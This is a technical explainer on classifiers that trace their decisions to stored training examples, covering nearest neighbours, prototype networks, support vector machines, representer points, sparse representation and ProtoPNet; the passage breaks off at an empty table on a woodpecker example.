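# Interpretability by construction: tracing a classifier's decisions to stored training examples

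## What it means to trace a decision to training examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a bird species or a comment to "toxic" or "harmless". A language model choosing its next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary is also a classifier. Developers usually fit a classifier to a training set, a large collection of example inputs, usually with the right class attached to each, rather than writing its rules by hand. Once fitted, most modern classifiers no longer use the examples. They compute their answers from millions or billions of numbers, and no one can tell by inspecting those numbers which examples led to a given answer.

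Some classifiers keep training examples, or stand-ins for them, and compute every prediction from the similarity between the new input and a handful of these. Their designers call them interpretable by construction, meaning that the explanation a person sees is part of the computation that made the prediction. The usual alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes for a finished model. The value of a built-in explanation depends on what it means to trace a decision to an example, and writers use that phrase in at least three ways.

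### Neighbours and prototypes

The simplest classifier of this sort, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, dates from the 1950s. Rudin, Chen and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that the traditional version needs no training. It stores the training set, finds the k stored examples closest to the new input, and predicts the majority class among them.

A classifier with k = 3 has a training set of herons and egrets. For a new photograph of a wading bird, the three nearest training examples are a heron at distance 0.2, another heron at 0.3 and an egret at 0.5. Two of the three are herons, so the classifier labels the new photograph a heron.

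*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes this as an election in which every training point has a vote, but the k nearest have equal positive weight and the rest have zero. With 50,000 stored photographs and k = 3, 49,997 have no weight in this answer. A model with only a few non-zero terms is sparse. Sparsity helps a reader, but Rudin and colleagues warn against equating it with interpretability. For example, an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be very sparse, but hardly anyone would find it easy to follow.

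But distance between what? Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, since the same heron shifted slightly to the left differs at almost every pixel. So modern versions put an encoder in front. This is the trained part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the space of all such representations is the latent space. If f is the encoder, the distance between a new input x and a stored example xᵢ is

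$$d(x, x_i) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert_2,$$

the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Rudin and colleagues point out that learning an encoder and then measuring straight-line distance is mathematically the same as learning a new distance for the original inputs. Training the encoder, in other words, settles what counts as similar.

Searching the whole training set for every input is slow, and the nearest neighbour may be an odd specimen of its class. A prototype gets around both problems. It is a stored vector to which the model compares inputs, equal to or near the representation of training examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network with m prototypes p₁ to pₘ that computes a score for each class k from the squared distances to all of them:

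$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, \lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

The last step turns the scores into probabilities. Training sets the weights W along with the network's other parameters. If each class has one prototype, with weight −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

That formula doesn't tie prototypes to real data, so Li and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective. One pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training example, and the other pulls every encoded training example towards some prototype. For handwritten digits they used 15 prototypes and 55,000 training images. Each prediction uses all 15 distances, which are still few enough to check. The prototypes end up near encoded training images but don't necessarily match them, and a decoder (a network that turns representations back into images)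 shows what each prototype looks like. Some later designs, including the bird classifier ProtoPNet, make the match exact by projection, a training step that replaces each learned prototype with the representation of its nearest training example or image patch.

### The case for explaining by example

In case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program solves a new problem by using similar past ones. Mechanics do this when they remember another car with the same symptoms, and lawyers do it when they argue from precedent. Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed the approach in the early 1980s. By 1987 Kevin Ashley had written HYPO, a program that modelled arguments about American trade-secret law using past and hypothetical cases.

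If people already decide by matching cases, they should find a classifier easier to understand when its output takes the form of cases. In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) cite field studies of the fire service, where skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical one and do what usually works there. Their own model sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation and the few features that matter for it. To test these descriptions, they asked 24 people to assign recipes, given only as ingredients, to clusters. People who saw a prototype recipe for each cluster chose correctly 85.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% when they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model. Participants took about as long either way and reported no preference. This is decent evidence that an example can summarise a group of data well, but weaker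 evidence about explaining decisions, because nobody in the experiment had to work out why a classifier had given a particular answer.

Another advantage is that a person can look at every example if the list is short. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) explains why the number of examples matters. If a model uses n training examples to make a decision, showing the user all n gives a complete explanation, but a large n is too much to read. Showing only some of them can support a different answer from the model's. With five neighbours, for instance, the nearest two might be egrets and the next three herons. The model would answer "heron", but showing only the nearest two would suggest "egret". Reducing n keeps the explanation short and complete, though it may make the model less accurate.

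The argument that most persuades designers, however, is that an explanation cannot be wrong about the model's computation if it is that computation. Its best-known advocate is the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes of the post hoc kind. If a separate explanation matched the original model on every input, it would be equivalent to that model, and no one would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

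Two models can reach the same answers from different features, so a model that matches another's outputs does not necessarily explain its decisions. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model can depend on race even if COMPAS does not. She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, because they don't show what the classifier did with those parts. The map for "Siberian husky" can look much like the map for "transverse flute".

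Rudin's remedy is to build models whose form people can understand, and to stop assuming that this reduces accuracy. She came to this view through a project on electrical failures in New York City, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and repairing the data led to significant improvements. She also argues more generally that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), and that a large enough set probably includes one that people can understand. She presents this as a plausibility argument. For tables of data, the understandable model might be a short list of rules. For images, where sparsity in pixels makes no sense, she turns to case-based reasoning and to networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes. She writes that the explanations these networks give "are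 the actual computations of the model".

The case against post hoc methods is strongest when the explanation is itself a small model standing in for a large one. It is weaker against a narrower claim, such as "covering the beak halves the heron score", which may be exactly true of a classifier without reproducing the rest of it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put the objection more carefully in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. They grant that post hoc methods can meet these conditions, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do. For example, a classifier that has never seen an image with a grey square over the beak may respond to the square itself. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*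 (2025) describes an ongoing debate about post hoc methods, in which the most prominent position is Rudin's call to abandon them.

The built-in explanation also has a limit, because it covers only the steps after the encoder. It fully explains how the three distances produced the vote for "heron", but not why the first distance was 0.2. Su and colleagues, who attach nearest-neighbour classifiers and other simple models to the representations of existing language models, state explicitly that their explanations are faithful to the attached classifier and not to the original network.

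### Three senses of "traceable"

In one sense, the wading bird's classification traces to all three neighbours, because the program used each one to calculate the prediction. This sense of tracing is use in the computation, which anyone with access to the program can verify. The egret counts as much as the herons here, although its label was outvoted.

Deleting the nearest heron from the store leaves the heron at 0.3 and the egret at 0.5, and the fourth-nearest photograph gets the third vote. The prediction is still heron, two votes to one, if that photograph shows a heron, but changes to egret if it shows an egret. The deleted photograph had the same distance and the same vote in both cases, but the prediction depended on it only when the fourth-nearest photograph showed an egret. This second property, that the prediction would change if the example were gone, is called counterfactual dependence.

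| Stored photograph | Votes on the input? | Deleting it flips the answer if the fourth neighbour is a heron? | Deleting it flips the answer if the fourth neighbour is an egret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron at 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heron at 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egret at 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Fourth neighbour | No | No | No |

Whether a decision depends on a training example is partly determined by the rest of the training set. *Integrated Influence* (2025) separates the unique information in an example from the information it shares with others, and notes that removing one example takes away only the unique part. Ten near-identical photos of the same heron could together determine the classifier's answer, even though removing any one of them would not change it. Knowing which examples would change a decision if removed is still useful in practice. Su and colleagues suggest that a person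 who objects to the decision could use those examples to contest it.

So far the test has kept the encoder fixed, which makes it a mild one. The encoder that produced the distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 was shaped by the whole training set, including the removed heron and thousands of photographs that got no vote. The strict version of the test removes the example and retrains the model from scratch, so every distance may shift. The answer might then flip even with a heron in fourth place, or after removing a photograph that was never among the neighbours. The three neighbours are therefore not the only data behind the answer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran the strict test on ordinary neural networks. Removing up to 20 nearest neighbours changed about 1% of predictions on handwritten digits and roughly a fifth on small colour photographs.

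Even when the distance between two pictures is known, a person may not be able to see why the model treats them as similar. A distance of 0.2 is calculated from two lists of numbers and does not show whether the encoder responded to the bend of the neck or to the reeds and grey water in both backgrounds. The photographs look the same to the user in either case. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. The opposite error seems at least as worrying, since a user may see an obvious likeness that had nothing to do with the distance. Madsen and colleagues make a related distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. In their example, an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. One can predict exactly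 what changing the variable will do and still misunderstand what it represents.

A training example can also resemble an output without the model having used it or depended on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if its content supports an output, and contributive to the degree that the model would differ if trained without it. A web page giving the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres corroborates that answer from any language model, even one whose training data never contained the page. Madsen and colleagues' system retrieves training text with representations close to that of its output. They label this feature "Similarity not causation" and do not claim that the retrieved documents influenced the output.

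Two established research programmes use scores to explain predictions. Feature attribution tries to establish how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a prediction (Zhang, Han and colleagues, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Training data attribution tries to trace the prediction back to the training examples that influenced it (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, 2026). The simplest method for scoring training examples is leave-one-out, which removes one example, retrains the model and records the difference. Scoring all 55,000 digits used by Li and colleagues this way would take 55,000 further training runs. Zhang and colleagues describe many later methods, including influence functions, as approximations to leave-one-out that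 need less computation.

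## Mathematical results: predictions as weighted sums over training examples

Some classifiers need no retraining to show how much each training example contributes to a prediction. Their formula is already a sum with one term per example:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, k(x, x_i) + b .$$

The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity between the new input x and the training example xᵢ. That example's weight is wᵢ, and b is a constant. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Nearest-neighbour voting has much the same form, except that its weights depend on the input.

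A weighted sum over training examples can equal a prediction but explain little about it. If all 50,000 weights are non-zero, the sum is too long for anyone to read. The program may also compute the prediction some other way, in which case other sums may equal it too.

### Support vector machines

The support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The only training examples with non-zero weight, called support vectors, are those at the edge of the gap and, when the classes overlap, those inside it or on the wrong side.

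Suppose a program sorts birds by a single measurement. The training set has egrets at 1 and 2 and herons at 4 and 7. The widest gap runs from 2 to 4, so the boundary falls at 3. If the kernel is the product of two measurements, the heron at 4 gets weight ½, the egret at 2 gets −½, and the other two birds get zero:

$$s(x) = \tfrac12 (4x) - \tfrac12 (2x) - 3 = x - 3 .$$

A new bird at 6 scores 3, so the classifier labels it a heron. The training bird most like it, the heron at 7, has zero weight, so the explanation consists of two borderline birds instead. This is typical, because support vectors are the hard cases near the boundary, whereas prototypes usually represent ordinary cases.

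Support vector machines are unusual in that zero weight guarantees that no prediction depends on the example, even under the strict removal test. Deleting the heron at 7 and retraining leaves the boundary at 3. More generally, with a fixed kernel and fixed settings, retraining on only the support vectors gives the same classifier.

A non-zero weight does not guarantee that deleting the example will change a given prediction. Deleting the heron at 4 moves the boundary to 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7, which changes the answer for a bird at 4.2 but not for the bird at 6. The guarantee for zero-weight examples also holds only if the kernel stays fixed. If a trained encoder supplies the measurements, the heron at 7 may have affected them through the encoder's training.

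### The representer theorem and representer points

Models other than support vector machines can also be written as weighted sums over training examples. The representer theorem covers models that minimise their training error plus a penalty on the size of the fitted function, where the function comes from the space defined by a chosen kernel. Under mild conditions, the best function is a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each training example.

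Any candidate function is the sum of a part made of kernel terms from the training examples and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the predictions for the training examples, so it can't reduce the error, but it adds to the penalty. The function that minimizes error plus penalty therefore has no remainder and consists only of the kernel terms.

Whether the weights are sparse depends on how the model measures error, not on this argument. A support vector machine assigns no error to an example that is on the correct side of the decision boundary and outside the margin, so that example gets zero weight. With squared error, almost every example has a nonzero weight.

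Deep networks fall outside the classical theorem, because their functions don't live in such a space and their training rarely finds a global minimum. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, got round both problems by applying the idea to the last layer alone. Let fᵢ be the encoder's representation of training example i, and let the matrix Θ be the last layer, so that the class scores of a test input t are Θfₜ. Two conditions matter. Training must include a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on the last layer, with λ greater than zero, and it must have reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole objective is zero. Then

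$$\Theta f_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial (\Theta f_i)},$$

where Lᵢ is the loss (the training error) on example i. The proof takes two lines. At a stationary point the average gradient of the loss with respect to Θ, plus 2λΘ, equals zero. Solving for Θ gives a weighted sum of the training representations, and multiplying by fₜ gives the formula.

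With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, if the network gives example i a probability p for its correct class, the example's weight on that class is (1 − p)/(2λn). With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, an example at 90% has weight 0.005 and one at 60% has weight 0.02. The examples that the network fits worst therefore have the largest weights, much as in a support vector machine, but no weight is exactly zero because p never reaches 1. All 1,000 examples contribute, and a user sees only the few largest terms.

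The weights can also be negative, and the negative weights revealed a labeling problem that a list of similar images would have missed. One of the networks that Yeh and colleagues studied misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. Each showed an antelope near another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. Training on these images had made the network less likely to predict "antelope". The team also flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then checked the examples with the largest weights first. This method found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the corrected data gave a more accurate classifier.

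Ordinary training does not fully meet the conditions, because it stops near a stationary point without reaching it. The team therefore finishes the last layer with a more exact optimiser. If a network was trained without the penalty, they refit its last layer to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this took under a minute, and the reconstructed outputs correlated almost perfectly with the actual ones. However, the equation is exact only for the refitted layer, so it is hard to say whether the method is post hoc or built in. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, classes it as post hoc but notes that it could count as intrinsic because it requires a particular model set-up. According to the survey, the method's main drawback is that it uses only the final layer's representation.

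The weights are also not unique. If 50,000 training images have representations of 512 numbers each, any 513 of those representations are linearly dependent, so infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same Θ. The formula gives one of these sets, based on how badly the network fits each example. That choice is sensible, but the network classifies an image by multiplying its representation by Θ, without using the sum.

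### Learning a short list

*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) computes a weighted sum over stored examples. It gives each stored example a key and a value, both computed by the encoder, and gives the new input a query. The match between the query and each key sets that example's weight. All weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The network averages the values with these weights and passes the average through one linear layer to get class scores.

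Softmax, the usual way to turn matches into weights, gives every example a positive weight. An alternative called sparsemax sets most weights to exactly zero, and an extra penalty in training can further reduce the number of examples with nonzero weight. The table shows the accuracy of each version and, in brackets, the median number of examples that together account for 90% of the weight.

| Data | Ordinary network | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsemax with penalty |
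|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 94.74% | 94.42% (2,320) | 94.42% (10) | 94.47% (2) |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 91.97% | 91.69% (1,453) | 91.44% (14) | 91.26% (3) |
| Census income (tabular data) | 85.68% | 85.64% (9,610) | 85.58% (57) | 85.41% (6) |

Going from thousands of examples to fewer than ten lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. Training is slower, taking about 4.45 times as long on CIFAR-10. Arık and Pfister also warn that lists of one or two examples can be worse explanations, because the network relies on features that separate the classes but mean less to a person.

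On the clothing pictures, a network trained only to get the right answer from the weighted average reached 94.21% accuracy. But among its correct answers, only about 10% of the weight went to stored examples with the predicted label, roughly what random choice would give with ten classes. The network had apparently learned to use stored examples of one class to stand for another, so that sandals, say, could stand for "coat". Each prediction was still an exact weighted sum over training examples, but it was useless as an explanation. When the network was also trained to get the right answer from the input's own value, and from an equal mixture of that value and the weighted average, the share of weight on the predicted label rose to about 93%, with accuracy at 94.45%.

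Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, use a different method to explain each prediction with few training examples. They train an ordinary network as the predictor, together with a second model that shares its encoder but scores inputs by a weighted sum over training examples. The training objective combines the predictor's error, the disagreement between the two models, and the expected number of non-zero weights. They measure faithfulness as the share of test inputs on which both models choose the same class.

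The experiments used three small tabular datasets and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Fitting the example-based model after the predictor had finished training gave good accuracy but low faithfulness when the list of examples was short. Using the example-based model as the predictor made faithfulness perfect by definition but lowered accuracy. Training the two models jointly came close to the best accuracy and kept faithfulness high. On the CIFAR-10 images, the ten most heavily weighted examples included one representative picture for each class.

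A user can compare the two outputs on any input and ignore the explanation when they differ. But even when they agree, the predictor has reached the class through its own last layer, without using the examples. As Rudin warned in discussing COMPAS, two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The shared encoder and joint training make the reasons more likely to match than they would be for two unrelated models, but don't guarantee it. ProtoAttend avoids this problem because it uses the examples to make the prediction.

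### Faces as mixtures of other faces

An older method chooses its examples by solving a small optimisation problem for each new input. Wright, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, proposed it for identifying people in photographs. Sparse representation classification works as follows:

1. Turn each training photograph into a list of numbers, scale it to length 1, and make it a column of a large matrix X. The columns for person i form the block Xᵢ.
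2. Write the new photograph y as a combination Xα of the training photographs. Among the combinations that fit, choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is a practical substitute for using as few photographs as possible, which is too slow to compute.
3. For each person in turn, keep only the weights on that person's photographs and measure what they fail to explain, the residual ‖y − Xᵢαᵢ‖.
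4. Name the person with the smallest residual.

The method works because well-aligned photographs of one face under different lights lie close to a space of few dimensions, so a new photograph of that face is nearly a weighted sum of old ones. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues found in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011) that, after correcting for shadows and highlights, about nine dimensions were enough to represent each person's photographs in one standard database. To handle scarves, sunglasses and damaged pixels, the method adds an error term e to the weighted sum and keeps the sum of the absolute values of e's entries small too. The survey *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) notes that nothing in the procedure is specific to faces and relates it to nearest-neighbour classifiers.

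This is attractive as an explanation because the answer comes with a short list of photographs and their exact shares. However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2012) argued in *Collaborative Representation based Classification for Face Recognition* that the method works mainly because it mixes photographs of everybody at once, not because the list is short. Most databases hold only a few pictures of each person, and because faces are broadly alike, other people's pictures help to fill in what is missing. Yi Ma, who co-wrote the original method, was also a co-author of this paper.

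To test this, they replaced the sum of absolute weights with the sum of squared weights, which spreads the weight over every photograph in the database. On FRGC, a collection of face photographs taken under uncontrolled lighting, they used nine training photographs for each of 316 people and varied the number of features describing each photograph.

| Method | 100 features | 400 features | 700 features |
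|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 70.9% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Each person's photographs separately | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Everyone's photographs, sparse weights | 91.2% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Everyone's photographs, dense weights | 85.2% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

Sparsity raises accuracy by six points with 100 features but doesn't improve it with 700. Zhang and colleagues explain that with many features the weights concentrate on the right person even without a sparsity constraint, while with few features they spread across people unless constrained. Combining everyone's photographs improves accuracy by at least ten points over fitting each person separately once there are 400 features. Dense weights are also much faster to compute. On another database both versions reached 97.9%, but the sparse one took 5.4 seconds per photograph with the solver used for most of the tests, and the dense one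 took 0.0033 seconds. A quicker sparse solver reduced the time to 0.13 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Combining photographs across classes stops helping when there are plenty of training pictures. With 350 photographs each of men and women, fitting the sexes separately classified 94.9% correctly, compared with 93.7% for dense joint weights and 92.3% for sparse ones.

*Is Face Recognition Really a Compressive Sensing Problem?* (Shi and colleagues, 2011) reported that plain least squares was more accurate, more robust and faster than the sparse method. Wright and colleagues, who invented the sparse method, pointed out in a 2011 reply that the comparison had used 300 random measurements of each picture for their method but all 19,800 pixels for least squares. When both methods used full pictures, the sparse method got 80% right and the two least-squares versions got 68.5% and 77.75%. After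 random damage to 60% of the pixels, the sparse method got 99.3% right and least squares got about 59%.

That last gap seems to come from sparsity in the pixel errors rather than in the weights over training photographs. The method has a sum of absolute values for each, and Wright and colleagues credit the robustness to the sum over pixel errors. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that keeps the pixel errors sparse but uses dense weights over the photographs. It identified every face with 60% of the pixels damaged. With 80% damaged, it identified 51% of faces, compared with 37.5% for the fully sparse method.

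By contrast, *Sparseness helps* (2015) found that sparse weights contribute to accuracy and proposed a classifier that combines them with dense ones. Based on the numbers above, sparse weights over training photographs probably help when the features are poor and otherwise make little difference to accuracy. A designer who wants a short list of photographs can usually have one, with a loss of at most 1.3 points of accuracy in the FRGC results above. But the method's accuracy is not evidence that the listed photographs are the ones that matter, since a method that uses all 2,844 is about as accurate.

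### Two exact accounts of one input

An input can also equal several different weighted sums of training examples that lead to different answers. Take three training examples, each a list of two numbers: a = (1, 0) in class A, and b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2 in class B. The new input y = (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + √2c.

Under 2a + b, class A explains (2, 0) and leaves a residual of 1, while class B explains (0, 1) and leaves a residual of 2, so the answer is A. Under a + √2c, class A explains (1, 0) and leaves a residual of √2, about 1.41, while class B explains (1, 1) and leaves a residual of 1, so the answer is B.

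| Account of y | Sum of absolute weights | Residual of A | Residual of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| a + √2c | 2.41 | 1.41 | 1 | B |

Both accounts use two examples and reproduce the input exactly. The sparse solver returns a + √2c because its weights add up to 2.41, compared with 3 for the other account, so the classifier assigns the input to class B. Minimising the sum of squared weights gives a third account, 1.25a + 0.25b + 1.06c, in which both residuals are exactly 1.25. The dense classifier of Zhang and colleagues divides each residual by the size of that class's weights, which breaks the tie in favour of A.

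Wright and colleagues acknowledge that when there are more training examples than measurements, some criterion must select one solution, and different penalties can select quite different ones. They hold that the choice of penalty should follow from what is known about the problem. A physical argument can guide that choice for faces and lighting, but there is seldom one for the numbers inside a trained encoder.

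This does not make the explanation false, since the program used a and c, and its answer depends on c. If c is deleted, 2a + b is the only mixture left, so the answer becomes A. But even if y is exactly a given mixture, the examples in it aren't necessarily the ones responsible for the answer, because the mixture depends on both the input and the rule for choosing among mixtures. The weights in representer points can also be chosen in more than one way. The same is true to a lesser degree of support vector machines, since the joint weight of two identical herons on the edge of the gap can be divided between them in any proportion.

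A related problem arises in image classifiers that use words instead of stored photographs, describing a picture as a sparse mixture of concepts such as "animal" or "furry". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) points out that such a classifier can correctly label a cat while listing "vehicle" among its concepts. Its method makes the solver follow a path through a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal, cat. In effect, this adds a rule people would endorse for choosing among mixtures, and it improves the concepts the solver recovers.

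### Small subsets that determine the whole classifier

Sparse representation uses only a few photographs to classify each face, but it uses different ones for different faces, so the program has to keep them all. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied a stricter condition, in which one small subset of the data determines the classifier's answer to every input. A sample compression scheme consists of two procedures. The first picks k of the n labelled training examples, and the second builds a classifier from those k alone. The classifier must label all n examples correctly. In the bird example, the scheme can keep just the egret at 2 and the heron at 4 and put the boundary halfway between them. Any support vector machine that separates its training set perfectly yields such a scheme, in which the first procedure keeps the support vectors and the second retrains on them.

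The attraction for theorists is that compression implies accuracy on new data. The classifier depends on only k examples, so the other n − k act as a test that it has passed. A bad classifier might pass by luck, and the more subsets there are to choose from, the more chances luck has. Accounting for this gives a bound. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, and k is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

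$$\text{error} \le \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k} + \ln (1/\delta)}{n-k} .$$

With 10,000 examples, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most about 1.5%. With k = 1,000, the bound rises to 36%, which is too loose to be much use. So a short list of examples is easier to read and can also give a tighter bound on the error rate.

The result applies to the classifier as a whole and doesn't identify which of the 20 examples mattered for a particular input. It also assumes that the 20 examples are enough to determine the classifier. If an encoder trained on all 10,000 examples first turns the pictures into numbers, the classifier depends on more than those 20 and the bound no longer holds. The bound does hold if the encoder was trained on separate data.

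### Whole networks as kernel machines

One theorem covers the encoder. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argues that any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a weighted sum over its training examples. He describes a network's parameters as "a superposition of the training examples".

The derivation is short. Gradient descent changes the parameters w a little at each step, in the direction that reduces the total loss. With very small steps, w moves along a smooth path. As it moves, the output y(x) for any input x moves too, and the chain rule splits that movement into one piece per training example. The piece for example i is large when two things hold: the loss on example i is still sensitive to its output, and the parameter changes that move y(xᵢ) also move y(x). Adding up the pieces over the whole of training gives

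$$y(x) = y_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)\, dt ,$$

where y₀ is the untrained model and the integral runs along the path. Domingos calls K the path kernel. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same adjustments to the parameters tended to move both outputs in the same direction during training. The weight aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss on example i was pushing.

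For very small steps, the identity is correct wherever the path kernel is non-zero, but calling the result a kernel machine is misleading. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights are fixed once training ends. Here, as Domingos notes, both the aᵢ and the constant term depend on the input x. If weights may vary freely with the input, almost any function can be written in this form, for instance by picking one training example and setting its weight to whatever gives the right answer. The result is therefore informative only because the derivation supplies particular weights. Even those weights are partly a matter of convention. Domingos gives an equivalent version in which every weight is −1 and the loss has moved inside the kernel. This leaves each example's total contribution unchanged but attributes it to similarity instead of weight.

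He also lists the need for small steps as a limitation and leaves open how well the approximation holds with larger ones. He considers the approximation good in practice because large steps make training diverge.

The bigger obstacles to using the sum as an explanation are its length and the computation it requires. It includes every training example, and there is no reason for most terms to be zero. Computing it exactly for a network trained on 50,000 images over 10,000 full passes would take 500 million gradients, each as long as the network's list of parameters. The trained network does none of this computation when it classifies. The theorem shows that a decomposition over training examples exists, but doesn't make it short enough to read, so Domingos's claim that the result "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability in deep networks is right only in a rather abstract sense.

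The terms also do not predict how the score would change if an example were removed from the training set. All the examples together determine the path that the parameters follow during training, so retraining without one of them changes the path and every other term in the sum. Subtracting one heron's term from the final score therefore does not, in general, give the score that a network trained without that heron would produce.

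### What the encoder leaves open

For deep networks, the weighted sums that a person can read cover only the computation after the encoder. Su and colleagues state the same limit for their classifiers. Arık and Pfister acknowledge that the encoder's parameters embody the information in the whole training set, and they claim only that the heavily weighted prototypes dominate the decision.

When a classifier calculates its answer from the weighted sum, as ProtoAttend does, it is certain that the listed examples entered the calculation with the stated weights and that an example with zero weight did not enter it after the encoder. Recomputing the weights without a stored example gives the exact effect of deleting it, as long as the encoder is held fixed. A support vector machine with a fixed kernel is the only case in which zero weight also means that retraining without the example would not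 change the classifier.

Visible resemblance between an input and the training examples is even harder to guarantee, because the sum is exact whatever features the encoder uses. Removing ProtoAttend's private code required a change to the training objective. Designers of image classifiers have mostly taken the same approach, building the resemblance they want into the encoder's training.

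## Accuracy tests of image classifiers built on prototypes

An ordinary image network can combine its encoder's features in any way that lowers the error, while a prototype network must decide by similarity to stored examples, so one would expect the prototype network to be less accurate. Designers have measured the difference mainly on CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about half the photographs used for testing, and on Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. The classes in both datasets differ in small details, such as the colour of a bird's crown or the shape of a headlamp, which suits a method that compares parts.

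### Prototypes drawn by a decoder

Li and colleagues started with easier images, using a network that contains an autoencoder. Training penalises any difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. The network got 99.22% of the test digits right, and a plain network of similar size got 99.23%. When the task was to identify the viewing angle of computer-rendered cars, the prototype network scored 93.5% and the plain one 94.2%, a difference of one image in the test set of 154.

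The decoder's pictures of the prototypes gave some idea of what the network had learned. All eleven car prototypes had the same average colour, presumably because a car's colour is unrelated to its angle. One digit prototype looked like a 2, but its strongest weights linked it to 7 and 8. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for photographs of real scenes. The paper's own network, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), has no decoder and uses pieces of real training photographs instead. Most later designs are based on it.

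### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet scores a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional encoder, which scans the picture with small filters, turns it into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing that part of the picture. Call each list a patch, z.
2. Each prototype pⱼ is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance from pⱼ to all 49 patches.
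3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the largest:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

4. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, so a close match counts for far more than a vague one. Because the network keeps only the maximum similarity, a matching head can score well wherever it appears in the image. Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes of its own, for a total of 2,000.

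Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They print three comparisons for the correct species and three for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
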